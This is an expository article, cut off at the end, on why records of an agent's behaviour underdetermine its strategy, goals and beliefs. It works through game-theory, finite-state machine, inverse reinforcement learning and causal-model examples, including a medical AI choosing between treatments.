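# Why predictions of an agent's behaviour fail when the context changes

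## What does it mean to predict an agent from its behaviour?

Predicting an agent from its behaviour means inferring what it will do next from a record of what it has done. An agent is anything that selects actions in response to its situation, such as a person, an animal, a chess program or a robot. People make such predictions all day and mostly get them right, and economists, animal psychologists and the engineers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on more formal versions of the same method. But every record comes from a limited range of situations, and an agent that always behaves as predicted within that range can behave differently as soon as it is outside it.

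### Three players with one record

The prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game, gives a small example. In each round, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. When the same two players meet repeatedly, though, each can base its moves on earlier rounds, so many strategies are possible.

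Suppose an observer watches three players in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, each with a partner who cooperates in the first ten rounds. All three players also cooperate in all ten rounds, so their records are identical. The first player always cooperates. The second plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. The third plays grim trigger, cooperating until the partner defects once and defecting from then on (the web page *Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* lists this rule as "mutually assured destruction"). Each partner then defects in round 11 and cooperates again from round 12 on.

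| | Rounds 1–10 | Round 11 | Round 12 | Round 13 | Round 14 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | cooperates | **defects** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Always cooperate | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Tit for tat | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Grim trigger | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |

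Because the moves are simultaneous, the three players still act alike in round 11. The observer can distinguish the unconditional cooperator from the other two in round 12, but cannot distinguish tit for tat from grim trigger until round 13. If the partner had kept defecting, tit for tat and grim trigger would both have defected in every later round, and the observer could not have told them apart.

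A *strategy* is the internal procedure, made up of goals, beliefs, rules or habits, by which an agent turns a situation into an action. *Behaviour* is the actions an observer can record, together with the situations in which the agent took them. A *policy* is a table of what the agent would do in every possible situation. Game theorists usually call this table a strategy, but separate words are useful because quite different procedures can produce the same table. In this case, the table has 1,024 rows for round 11 alone, one for each way the partner could have played the first ten rounds. The three players all agree in only one of those rows, the one with unbroken cooperation, which is the only history the observer has seen.

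A *context* is the range of situations an agent meets. It changes when new situations appear or when rare ones become common. *Equivalent strategies* produce the same behaviour in every situation observed so far, and a *separating situation* is one in which they call for different actions. Any history that ends in a defection by the partner separates always cooperating from tit for tat. Separating tit for tat from grim trigger requires a defection followed by a return to cooperation. A strategy is *identifiable* from a context if enough behavioural data from that context would determine it. None of these three strategies is identifiable from play with a partner who never defects, however long the play goes on.

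Some differences in how agents work internally don't affect predictions of their behaviour. For example, one tit-for-tat player might remember only the partner's last move, while another writes the whole game in a notebook and reads the bottom line. They have the same policy in the game despite their different procedures, so confusing them will never cause an observer to mispredict a move. Having the same policy in every situation that could arise is a more demanding condition. The two players may act differently if the notebook is taken away, even though they share a policy throughout the game.

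The harmful case is when two agents behave alike only in the situations someone has observed. The forum post *Isomorphic agents with different preferences* asks for models of agents that have different preferences but behave identically in a wide range of circumstances. One reply proposes two Markov chains, which are systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. The chains are almost the same, but one has a very improbable transition into a set of states that the other lacks. An observer could record both for a very long time and find no notable difference.

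### Why observers infer beliefs and goals

An observer could simply summarise how each of the three players behaves, as in "this one cooperates", but most people also attribute beliefs and aims: she trusts her partner, he wants a good arrangement to continue. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) explains what this adds by comparing three ways to predict a system. From the physical stance, one works out what the system will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its maker intended, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has springs or chips inside. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs and purposes. One then predicts that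 it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

The intentional stance is attractive because it requires little calculation. In Dennett's example, a human eavesdropper hears a woman on the telephone say that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up a bottle of wine. The eavesdropper predicts at once that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate every junction and near-collision on the route. Even when the intentional stance cannot single out one action, it narrows the options. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

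Predictive success of this kind does not establish how an agent works inside. Dennett separated the claim that people's behaviour shows a real pattern, which can be described in terms of belief and desire, from the claim that matching states inside the brain produce that pattern. He thought the first was beyond serious doubt and the second was plausible but might turn out false. He also saw that a description can fit behaviour well and still be worthless. One could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but the observer already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit.

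A goal can accurately summarise an agent's behaviour in one context and fail to predict it in the next. This is easiest to see in a machine with a short program. The forum essay *Reducing Agents* describes a robot that rolls forward, sweeps a camera across the scene and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. "It wants to get rid of blue things" predicts the robot well in an ordinary room. If someone fits a lens that inverts the colours, an agent that wanted less blue in the world would resist the lens or correct for it, but the robot carries on and shoots at yellow things. A second robot in the essay wins 37 games of Connect 4 in a row, but if a person briefly covers the top of the board as it drops its piece, it lets go anyway and behaves as if it had moved. Because programs can contain redundant code, a model shorter than the source code can have the same policy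 and never fail, so the essay goes too far when it concludes that any model simpler than the source code will fail in some context.

Dennett responded to worries about rival interpretations by granting that two schemes of belief and desire might predict a person about equally well, but he thought this possibility negligible in practice for creatures as complex as humans. A simple thermostat's inner states could be about the water in a tank just as well as the air in a room. If the thermostat also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer interpretations of those states would work. He borrowed a comparison with code-breaking, in which a longer coded text leaves less room for two unrelated decipherings. The comparison holds when the text is varied. A thousand copies of one coded message are no easier to decipher than one copy, and ten thousand rounds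 with a cooperative partner are similarly repetitive evidence about an agent.

### Underdetermination and "grue"

Philosophers of science call the general form of this problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that beliefs face experience only as a connected whole, so a failed prediction shows that something in the whole is wrong without showing what. Likewise, an observer's forecast rests on an assumed goal and an assumed belief, and when it fails, either could be at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes this problem from a second one, in which the same data may support several theories equally. It also distinguishes ties that further data could break from ties that no data could break. Quine accepted that unbreakable ties were possible too, between theories that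 are "logically incompatible and empirically equivalent" (quoted in Bergström, *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*). Strategies that share an entire policy are the counterpart of such theories, and a predictor can ignore the difference between them. Further data could break the tie between the three players, but the observation that would break it is the one the observer needed to predict.

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from 1955, shows why more data of the same kind do not help. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. Goodman concluded that learning from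 experience requires a prior distinction between predicates that we may project onto new cases and predicates that we may not, and he based it on which predicates people had projected successfully in the past. Grim trigger, which cooperates before the first defection and defects afterwards, has the same structure as a grue hypothesis, but it is much less contrived, and some people who play the repeated game do seem to follow it. Serious rival hypotheses about an agent can thus be stated in a sentence each, which weakens a common answer to underdetermination. Many philosophers refuse to worry about rival theories until somebody produces one; "give us a rival explanation", as the encyclopedia quotes Philip Kitcher, and then they will consider whether it is serious.

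### Two learners

Many of the agents on which researchers have tested these ideas are computer systems that learned what to do through *training*, in which an algorithm adjusts a system's numerical settings, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs score well on some measure. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a number, the *reward*, and the algorithm adjusts the settings to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

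Suppose a programmer trains a player this way for the repeated game, with partners who always cooperate and a reward equal to the two players' combined points. Cooperation then earns 6 points a round and defection 5, so training pushes the player towards cooperation. The reward does not distinguish between the three strategies in the table, because all three earn 6 points in every round. Which one the player learns depends on other things, including the *random seed*, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial settings and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can reach the same score with different policies. A partner who defects is *out of distribution* for this player, meaning outside the range of situations that its training covered. The term also applies to situations outside the range that an observer has watched.

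The agent learned its strategy from one body of experience, and the observer learned to predict the agent from another. In both cases, several answers fit the data. *Inductive bias* is a learning method's tendency to settle on some answers rather than others that fit the data equally well. Given the same evidence, an observer who merely counts past actions will expect the cooperation to continue, while one used to people who repay in kind will expect one act of retaliation and then peace. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* argues that an observer using Dennett's method can require a model of beliefs and goals to hold out of distribution, but must then add assumptions about the agent's cognitive architecture and inductive biases.

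A wrong assumption leads to more wrong forecasts in some pairings than in others. The next table shows the number of wrong forecasts in rounds 12 to 21, after the partner's single defection, for an observer who never revises the assumption.

| Player's actual strategy | Observer assumes "always cooperate" | Observer assumes tit for tat | Observer assumes grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 1 | 10 |
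| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The *sharpness* of a failure is how much predictive accuracy the observer loses for a given change of context. Here the change is always one defection by the partner, and the observer gets anywhere from none to all of the forecasts for the ten rounds wrong. An observer who does revise will do better, though not immediately. If the player defects in round 12, the observer can rule out unconditional cooperation but not tit for tat or grim trigger, so the forecast for round 13 again depends on the observer's bias.

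## Why can a record of behaviour fit many strategies?

A record fills in some rows of an agent's policy and leaves the others blank. If the agent has m possible actions in each situation and the observer has not seen k of the situations, each of the k blank rows can hold any of m actions. The record therefore fits m^k deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same situation. With 2 actions and 20 unobserved situations, that makes 2^20, or 1,048,576 policies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the observer had seen one of the 1,024 rows for round 11. That leaves 2^1,023 policies for that round alone, a number with 308 digits.

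Each new observation divides the count by m but gives no information about the rows that are still blank. If the observer sees one more of the 20 situations, half of the policies drop out and 524,288 remain. In each of the other 19, exactly half of the remaining policies still choose one action and half choose the other.

To turn a count of the policies that fit the record into a forecast, the observer has to give each policy a weight. An observer who weights them all equally will give each action in a new situation a 50% chance, however long the record is, and so can never learn from experience. With the same count, an observer who gives 99% of the weight to one policy and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,048,575 will predict that policy's action with about 99.5% confidence. Whether a large count matters for predicting a real agent depends on how the agent acquired its policy.

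### What an experimenter can learn about a machine

An agent with limited memory cannot follow every possible policy, which should help an observer. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied how much an outsider can learn about a machine with a finite number of internal states without opening it, only by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. The machine's current state determines its output, and each input moves the machine to its next state by a fixed rule.

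Tit for tat and grim trigger are both machines of this kind. Each has a cooperating state and a defecting state, but only tit for tat can go back to cooperating after it defects. The input sequence "defect, cooperate" is a *distinguishing experiment* for these two, meaning a sequence of inputs that makes them produce different outputs.

Such experiments can be fairly short. *Automata, experiments with*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, reports that if a machine has r states and no two behave alike under every sequence of inputs, r − 1 inputs are enough to tell any two apart. Put states in the same group if no experiment of a given length separates them. While any group still has more than one state, allowing one more input must split some group, because if it splits none, further inputs won't either. All r states start in one group, so after at most r − 1 splits each is on its own. To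 compare two machines, an observer can treat them as a single machine with the states of both. Tit for tat and grim trigger have four states between them, so three inputs are guaranteed to be enough, though two will do. By the same reasoning, an observer who knows that an agent has at most n states can determine its whole policy by trying every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs, restarting the agent each time.

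To be sure of identifying a machine from its behaviour, an experimenter needs a limit on its number of states. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes an experimenter who spends an hour pressing two buttons on a box with a light. Button 0 turns the light off and button 1 turns it on. A simple machine fits the record, but so does a larger one that behaves the same way until somebody presses button 1 four times in a row. The experimenter can test for that machine by pressing the button four times, but a machine that changes only after five presses, or fifty, would still fit. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, no algorithm can identify every machine whose number of states is unknown, although experimenters can identify a large share of them.

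Even with a known limit, the work can be enormous. A combination lock with 21 states and two buttons might open only after the right 20 presses and return to the start after a wrong one. There are 2^20 combinations to try, the same million or so as before. In *Testing finite-state machines*, Lee and Yannakakis (1994) found that for some machines, any single input sequence that reveals the starting state is exponentially long.

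Most machines take far fewer inputs to test. Suppose an experimenter knows that a machine started in one of two states and wants to find out which. For almost all machines with r states, m inputs and p outputs, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives an upper limit of log_m(log_p r) + 4 inputs. With a million states, two inputs and two outputs, the limit is about 8 inputs, compared with 999,999 in the worst case. But agents aren't a random sample of all possible machines, and a designer can deliberately build a hard case such as a lock.

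Moore also proved that an experimenter may be unable to discover a machine's starting state, even though they can distinguish any two of its states by experiment. This can happen with a machine that has only four states, two buttons and a light.

| State | Light | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

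If the light is off at first, the machine started in A, B or C. Pressing button 0 turns the light on if the machine was in A or C, but it moves to D in both cases, so no later test can show which of the two it started in. Pressing button 1 distinguishes C from A and B, but sends A and B to the same state. So if the machine started in A, the experimenter can rule out B or C, but not both. The online text *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to measuring an electron's position and velocity, because finding out one makes it impossible to find out the other.

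This doesn't affect predictions about the machine in front of the experimenter, because once it has reached D, it will behave the same way whether it came from A or C. The lost information matters for predicting a second copy that is still in its starting state, or the same machine after a reset. An experimenter with two copies could press button 0 on one and button 1 on the other to identify the starting state. People who study other people rarely have that option, and often cannot choose the inputs either.

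### Many goals behind one policy

An observer who attributes a goal to an agent is trying to predict its behaviour in all the situations the record doesn't cover, since a goal calls for some action in every situation. If the record determined the goal, and the agent pursued it well, the observer could work out what the agent would do in those situations.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the goals that fit a given policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the *dynamics*, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if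 no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list of numbers R, with one number per state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and Pₐ the table when it takes some other action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

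where I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. The inequality therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as the states any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives it from the definition of an optimal policy.

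Many rewards pass this test. Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, always passes, since the agent gains nothing by acting differently. If R passes, so does 2R, and the sum of two rewards that pass also passes. The observer can therefore never narrow the list to one goal by this test alone.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe a mouse in a maze without cheese. Every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so its searching looks the same as aimless wandering. Even a mouse that runs straight to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because of examples like these and partly because agents that respond to each other are difficult to model. The mouse examples support a weaker conclusion, because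 an experimenter could swap the cheese for another piece or feed the mouse beforehand, and many of these goals would then lead to different behaviour.

### Potential shaping

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of behaviour the same. The best-known such change is *potential shaping*. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which must be zero in any state where the task is over. The new reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is then

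R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a state's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two amounts cancel exactly. Only the potential of the starting state is left over. Every complete path from that state loses this same amount, so the same path remains best.

For example, suppose a courier robot has γ = 0.5. From its depot, it can either collect a parcel and then deliver it, or do a small job and finish. The potential is 2 at the depot, 10 while the robot is carrying the parcel, and 0 once it has finished.

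| Step | First reward | Change | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the parcel | 0 | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Hold the parcel for a step | 0 | 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −5 | −5 |
| Deliver the parcel and finish | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Do the small job and finish | 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |

Under the first reward, collecting and delivering the parcel is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the small job is worth 4. Under the second, the parcel is worth 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 and the small job 2. Both totals fall by the depot's potential, so the robot chooses the parcel either way. Yet the two rewards suggest quite different goals. Under the first, the robot gains from delivering parcels, whereas under the second it gains from collecting them, loses by holding them and gets nothing for delivering them.

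Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy whatever the dynamics, so an observer who confuses the two goals can still predict the robot correctly after someone moves the roads or makes wrong turns more likely. This holds only if the discount factor and the states in which the task ends stay the same. Suppose the robot knows that its shift will end as soon as it collects the parcel. Under the first reward, collecting is now worth 0, so the robot does the small job, which is worth 4. Under the second, collecting is still worth 3, so the robot goes for the parcel. A lower discount factor can also lead the robot to choose differently under the two rewards. If γ drops to 0.3, the parcel is worth 3 under the first reward, less than the small job, but under the second the parcel is worth 3 and the small job only 2.

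### When the dynamics change

Other changes to a reward are harmless only while the dynamics stay the same. One of these, which Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

Imagine a drinks machine that gives out coffee or tea at random, with equal chances. One customer values coffee at 10 and tea at −2, and another has the opposite tastes. A drink is worth 4 on average to each of them. Walking past is worth 3, so both buy a drink every day, and no record of their purchases will show who prefers what. Then somebody refills the machine so that it gives coffee 90% of the time. A purchase is now worth 8.8 to the coffee drinker but −0.8 to the tea drinker, who stops buying at once.

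Skalse and colleagues proved that this ambiguity has no limit in principle. For any reward function and any two sets of dynamics, there is a second reward function that has the same averages as the first under the old dynamics and any chosen averages under the new dynamics, for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof works by solving pairs of linear equations. If x is the value of coffee and y the value of tea, keeping the average before the refill at 4 requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 4, and making a purchase worth 100 after the refill requires 0.9x + 0.1y = 100. The solution is x = 124 and y = −116. A solution exists whenever the two sets of probabilities differ.

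The solution may be very strange, though. If the chance of coffee rises only from 50% to 51%, the value of a purchase can rise from 4 to 100 only for someone who values coffee at 4,804 and tea at −4,796. An observer who assumes that all drinks are worth between −10 and 10 can conclude that this small change shifts the value of a purchase by at most 0.2. The observer can therefore still guarantee some predictions, even though more than one reward fits the record.

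The theorem also requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome. If customers cared only about pressing the button, there would be nothing to redistribute and this kind of ambiguity would disappear. Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer may or may not be justified in assuming that rewards don't depend on outcomes, and it would be an odd assumption to make about customers at a drinks machine.

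If the environment stays the same, by contrast, most of the kinds of data studied are enough to compute an optimal policy, because the same behaviour is optimal under all the rewards that fit the data. An optimal agent's record even gives a little information about places the agent never goes. The rewards there can vary widely, but they cannot be high enough to make going there worthwhile.

### Goals and decision procedures

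All the agents so far have chosen the best action for their goals, but people don't always do so. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without knowing how well the agent makes decisions. They divided the agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is the procedure, including any biases, that turns R into the agent's policy, p(R). If any planner is allowed, every reward function fits every policy, because there is a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy.

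A fully rational agent picks the action with the highest total reward. One rival explanation of its behaviour is that the agent is anti-rational, always picking the lowest total, and that every reward has the opposite sign. The anti-rational courier robot values a delivery at −10 and the small job at −4. Its totals are −5 for the parcel and −4 for the small job, so it picks the parcel, as the rational robot does. The two robots act alike in every possible situation, since minimising the negative of a quantity is the same as maximising the quantity. The same method works for agents that are only partly rational. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as if it were its negative. Then −p with the reward −R reproduces all the choices of p with the reward R, including the mistakes.

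Agents with opposite goals can also behave the same way if their beliefs differ. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house and must call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, and he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds them. An observer could tell which by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but no such test exists for the rational and anti-rational robots.

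An observer cannot rule out absurd explanations, such as an anti-rational agent, by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for everything else. Both are therefore among the simplest explanations available. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

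These results assume a programming language in which such steps are short. Someone could invent a language with a one-character name for the sensible explanation, which would make it shorter than the silly ones. It is also a conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is much more complex than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change their mind when somebody argues with them. This is reasonable evidence, but well short of a proof. The tie between a goal and its reverse doesn't depend on the conjecture.

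Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure also counts the program's running time, the planner that ignores its reward is still about as complex as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because in each silly pair one of the two is trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes these pairs, but one can build new ones that use one trick in some situations and the other in the rest.

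More promising replies accept that the observer has to assume something about how the agent decides. *On the feasibility of learning, rather than assuming, human biases for reward inference* (Shah et al., 2019) uses machine learning to infer the planner. Besides the behaviour, the method needs either a starting assumption that the person is close to rational or some tasks for which the reward is already known. Another proposal treats human biases as efficient shortcuts for minds with limited time in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would make people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they do not. They also note that people regularly attribute goals to each other and often agree, and take this as a sign that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone.

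### What more data can settle

Sometimes a record fits many strategies only because it is short. Suppose a customer at the drinks machine makes mistakes, but makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In a common model of this, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If buying has a value of 4 and walking past has a value of 3, the customer buys on 73% of visits. Ten visits give only a rough idea of that rate. After a thousand, the estimate will usually be within 3 percentage points, and the observer can use it to estimate the difference in value between the two options. A perfectly rational customer would buy every time and reveal only that buying is better. Skalse and colleagues proved that mistakes of this kind narrow down the reward further than optimal behaviour does, provided the observer has the right model of the mistakes.

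But even a million visits to the original machine won't show whether the customer likes coffee or tea. The observer needs to see the customer use a machine with different odds. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that if an observer could watch a rational agent under all possible dynamics, the reward functions that fit its behaviour would differ only in harmless ways, such as whether all the rewards are twice as large.

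No amount or variety of behaviour can distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one with the opposite goal. This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, because a helper who picks the wrong explanation will work against everything the agent wants. It would not matter to a predictor who knew the agent's entire policy, since both explanations lead to the same forecasts. But real predictors know only part of the policy, and they use the explanation to guess the rest.

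A mediocre chess player who wins about half her games may want to win but be prone to blunders. Or she may want to lose but be so confused about how to do it that she keeps finding decent moves. Her games so far fit both explanations equally well. She then takes lessons, and an observer who has never seen her play after a lesson assumes they will make her better at getting what she wants. The observer should expect her to win more often if the first explanation is right, and to lose nearly every game if the second is.

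## What can be proved about an agent's choices in a new context?

The observer in the chess example did not know what the player wanted. Suppose instead that an observer knows what an agent wants, and knows that the agent understands the effects of its actions in the context where the observer has watched it. The agent may still have beliefs about a new context that the observer can't see. But these beliefs have to fit what the agent already knows, so the observer can sometimes prove that the agent will not take a particular action. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out when such proofs exist.

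### Causal models and interventions

They describe both the world and the agent's picture of it with a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables and from hidden factors. In a simple model of the weather, for example, air pressure affects both the reading on a barometer and the chance of rain. An *intervention* replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. If somebody holds the needle at "stormy", the reading no longer depends on the pressure, and the chance of rain stays the same. But someone who only watched the barometer would find that rain usually follows a stormy reading. Those observations would also fit a model in which the needle causes the rain, and the two models differ only in what they predict when somebody moves the needle.

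In the models that Bellot and colleagues use, the variables include the agent's decision, the information it has when it decides, and its *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well things turned out by the agent's standards. Their main results rest on three assumptions:

- The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model. The model only has to match how the agent behaves, so it need not correspond to any component inside the agent.
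- The agent is *grounded* in the observed environment, which means that for every action, its internal model gives the true probabilities of everything that could follow. This may be reasonable for a system that learned by reinforcement learning in that environment.
- The observer has enough data to know these probabilities too, including those for utility. The agent must therefore have tried every action at least occasionally.

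This record contains much more information than the list of moves in the prisoner's dilemma, because it includes how each action turned out. The proofs rely on these outcomes, which a grounded agent and a well-informed observer both know, and make little use of which actions the agent preferred.

### Two models of the same patients

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1. Hidden factors, such as fitness and attitudes to health, divide the patients into five equally common types, and the AI cannot see which type a patient is.

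The AI might, for example, have internal model A or B. The table shows whether each type of patient recovers (1) or not (0) in each model when blood pressure is at its natural level.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Treatment 0, model A | Treatment 0, model B | Treatment 1, model A | Treatment 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
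| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models agree in every row. In both, treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the AI gives treatment 1 whichever model it has. Data from any number of these patients would fit both models equally well.

Now suppose a hospital uses the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who were already at that level. The models differ on the other three types.

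| Patient type | Treatment 0, model A | Treatment 0, model B | Treatment 1, model A | Treatment 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Expected utility** | **0.2** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

With model A, the AI values treatment 1 at 0.8 and treatment 0 at 0.2, so it keeps giving treatment 1. With model B, it values treatment 1 at 0.4 and treatment 0 at 0.8, so it switches. The customers at the drinks machine behaved alike until the odds changed, and then made different choices because they had different tastes. Here the AI has the same goal in both cases, and only its beliefs differ.

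### How far apart the treatments could be

The *preference gap* of one action over another is the difference between their expected utilities in the agent's internal model. The observer doesn't know which model the agent has, but can work out how large or small the gap could be.

Types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is naturally at level 1, make up 40% of patients. Treatment 1 cures all of them, and treatment 0 cures half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at level 1, so the data are consistent with either treatment curing any share of them, from none to all. The expected utility of treatment 1 is therefore between 0.4 and 1, and that of treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.8.

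The lowest possible gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The lowest possible gap of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Bellot and colleagues write the same calculation using the observed probabilities. Let P₁(Z=1, Y=1) be the share of patients who have blood pressure 1 and recover when they get treatment 1, and so on. Then

lowest gap of treatment 1 over 0 = P₁(Z=1, Y=1) + P₀(Z=1, Y=0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

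lowest gap of treatment 0 over 1 = P₀(Z=1, Y=1) + P₁(Z=1, Y=0) − 1 = 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8

Since both numbers are negative, the AI could prefer either treatment. The data still narrow the possibilities, because without them both limits would be −1. The AI cannot believe, for instance, that treatment 0 is better by more than 0.4. Model B reaches this limit exactly. To reach the other limit, a model would need treatment 1 to cure types 2, 3 and 5 and treatment 0 to cure none of them.

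### When an observer can rule out an action

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can prove that at least one action is not the best under any internal model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the same action is the best under all of those models. When the agent chooses between two treatments, the definitions are equivalent, but an agent with ten possible actions may be weakly predictable even if the observer can rule out only one. Ruling out one action could be enough for safety if that action is the dangerous one.

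Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability after an intervention that fixes some variables at values z. Let c be the information the agent has about the case in front of it. For action d, let s be the share of observed cases with both c and z, u the average utility in those cases, and n the share of cases without z. Let S, U and N be the same three quantities for action d\*. An observer can rule out action d\* exactly when there is another action d for which

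(u × s) / (s + n) > (U × S + N) / (S + N)

The left side is the lowest value that d could have in any model that fits the data, and the right side is the highest value that d\* could have. If no action d passes the test, then for each d there are two models that fit the data, one in which d is better and one in which d\* is better. Bellot and colleagues prove this by constructing the worst case, in which d fails and d\* succeeds in every instance that did not already have the new condition.

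The formula is simpler if the agent knows nothing about the case except z. Let p be the share of observed cases that already had the new condition, whichever action the agent took, and let a and b be the average utilities of d and d\* in those cases. The test becomes pa > pb + 1 − p, which is the same as

p > 1 / (1 + a − b)

This requirement is easier to meet when the new condition was more common in the data. In the medical example, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so more than two-thirds of the patients would need to have had blood pressure 1 naturally, but only 40% did. If 70% had, with the same recovery rates among them, treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 would have been at least 0.05, and the observer could have proved that the AI would give treatment 1.

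Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, p must be more than a half even if d always works and d\* never does. The proofs therefore apply mainly when the change takes something that was already true in most cases and makes it true in all of them.

Predictions about a particular kind of case can be harder still. Suppose 80% of patients had blood pressure 1, a quarter of those were dizzy, and the AI knows who is dizzy. For patients in general, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if the recovery rates differ by more than 25 percentage points. But setting everyone's blood pressure to 1 might make the remaining 20% dizzy too. Up to half of the dizzy patients in the new context could then be people whose response nobody has seen, and no difference in recovery rates would be large enough to rule out treatment 0 for dizzy patients.

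### More environments and vaguer changes

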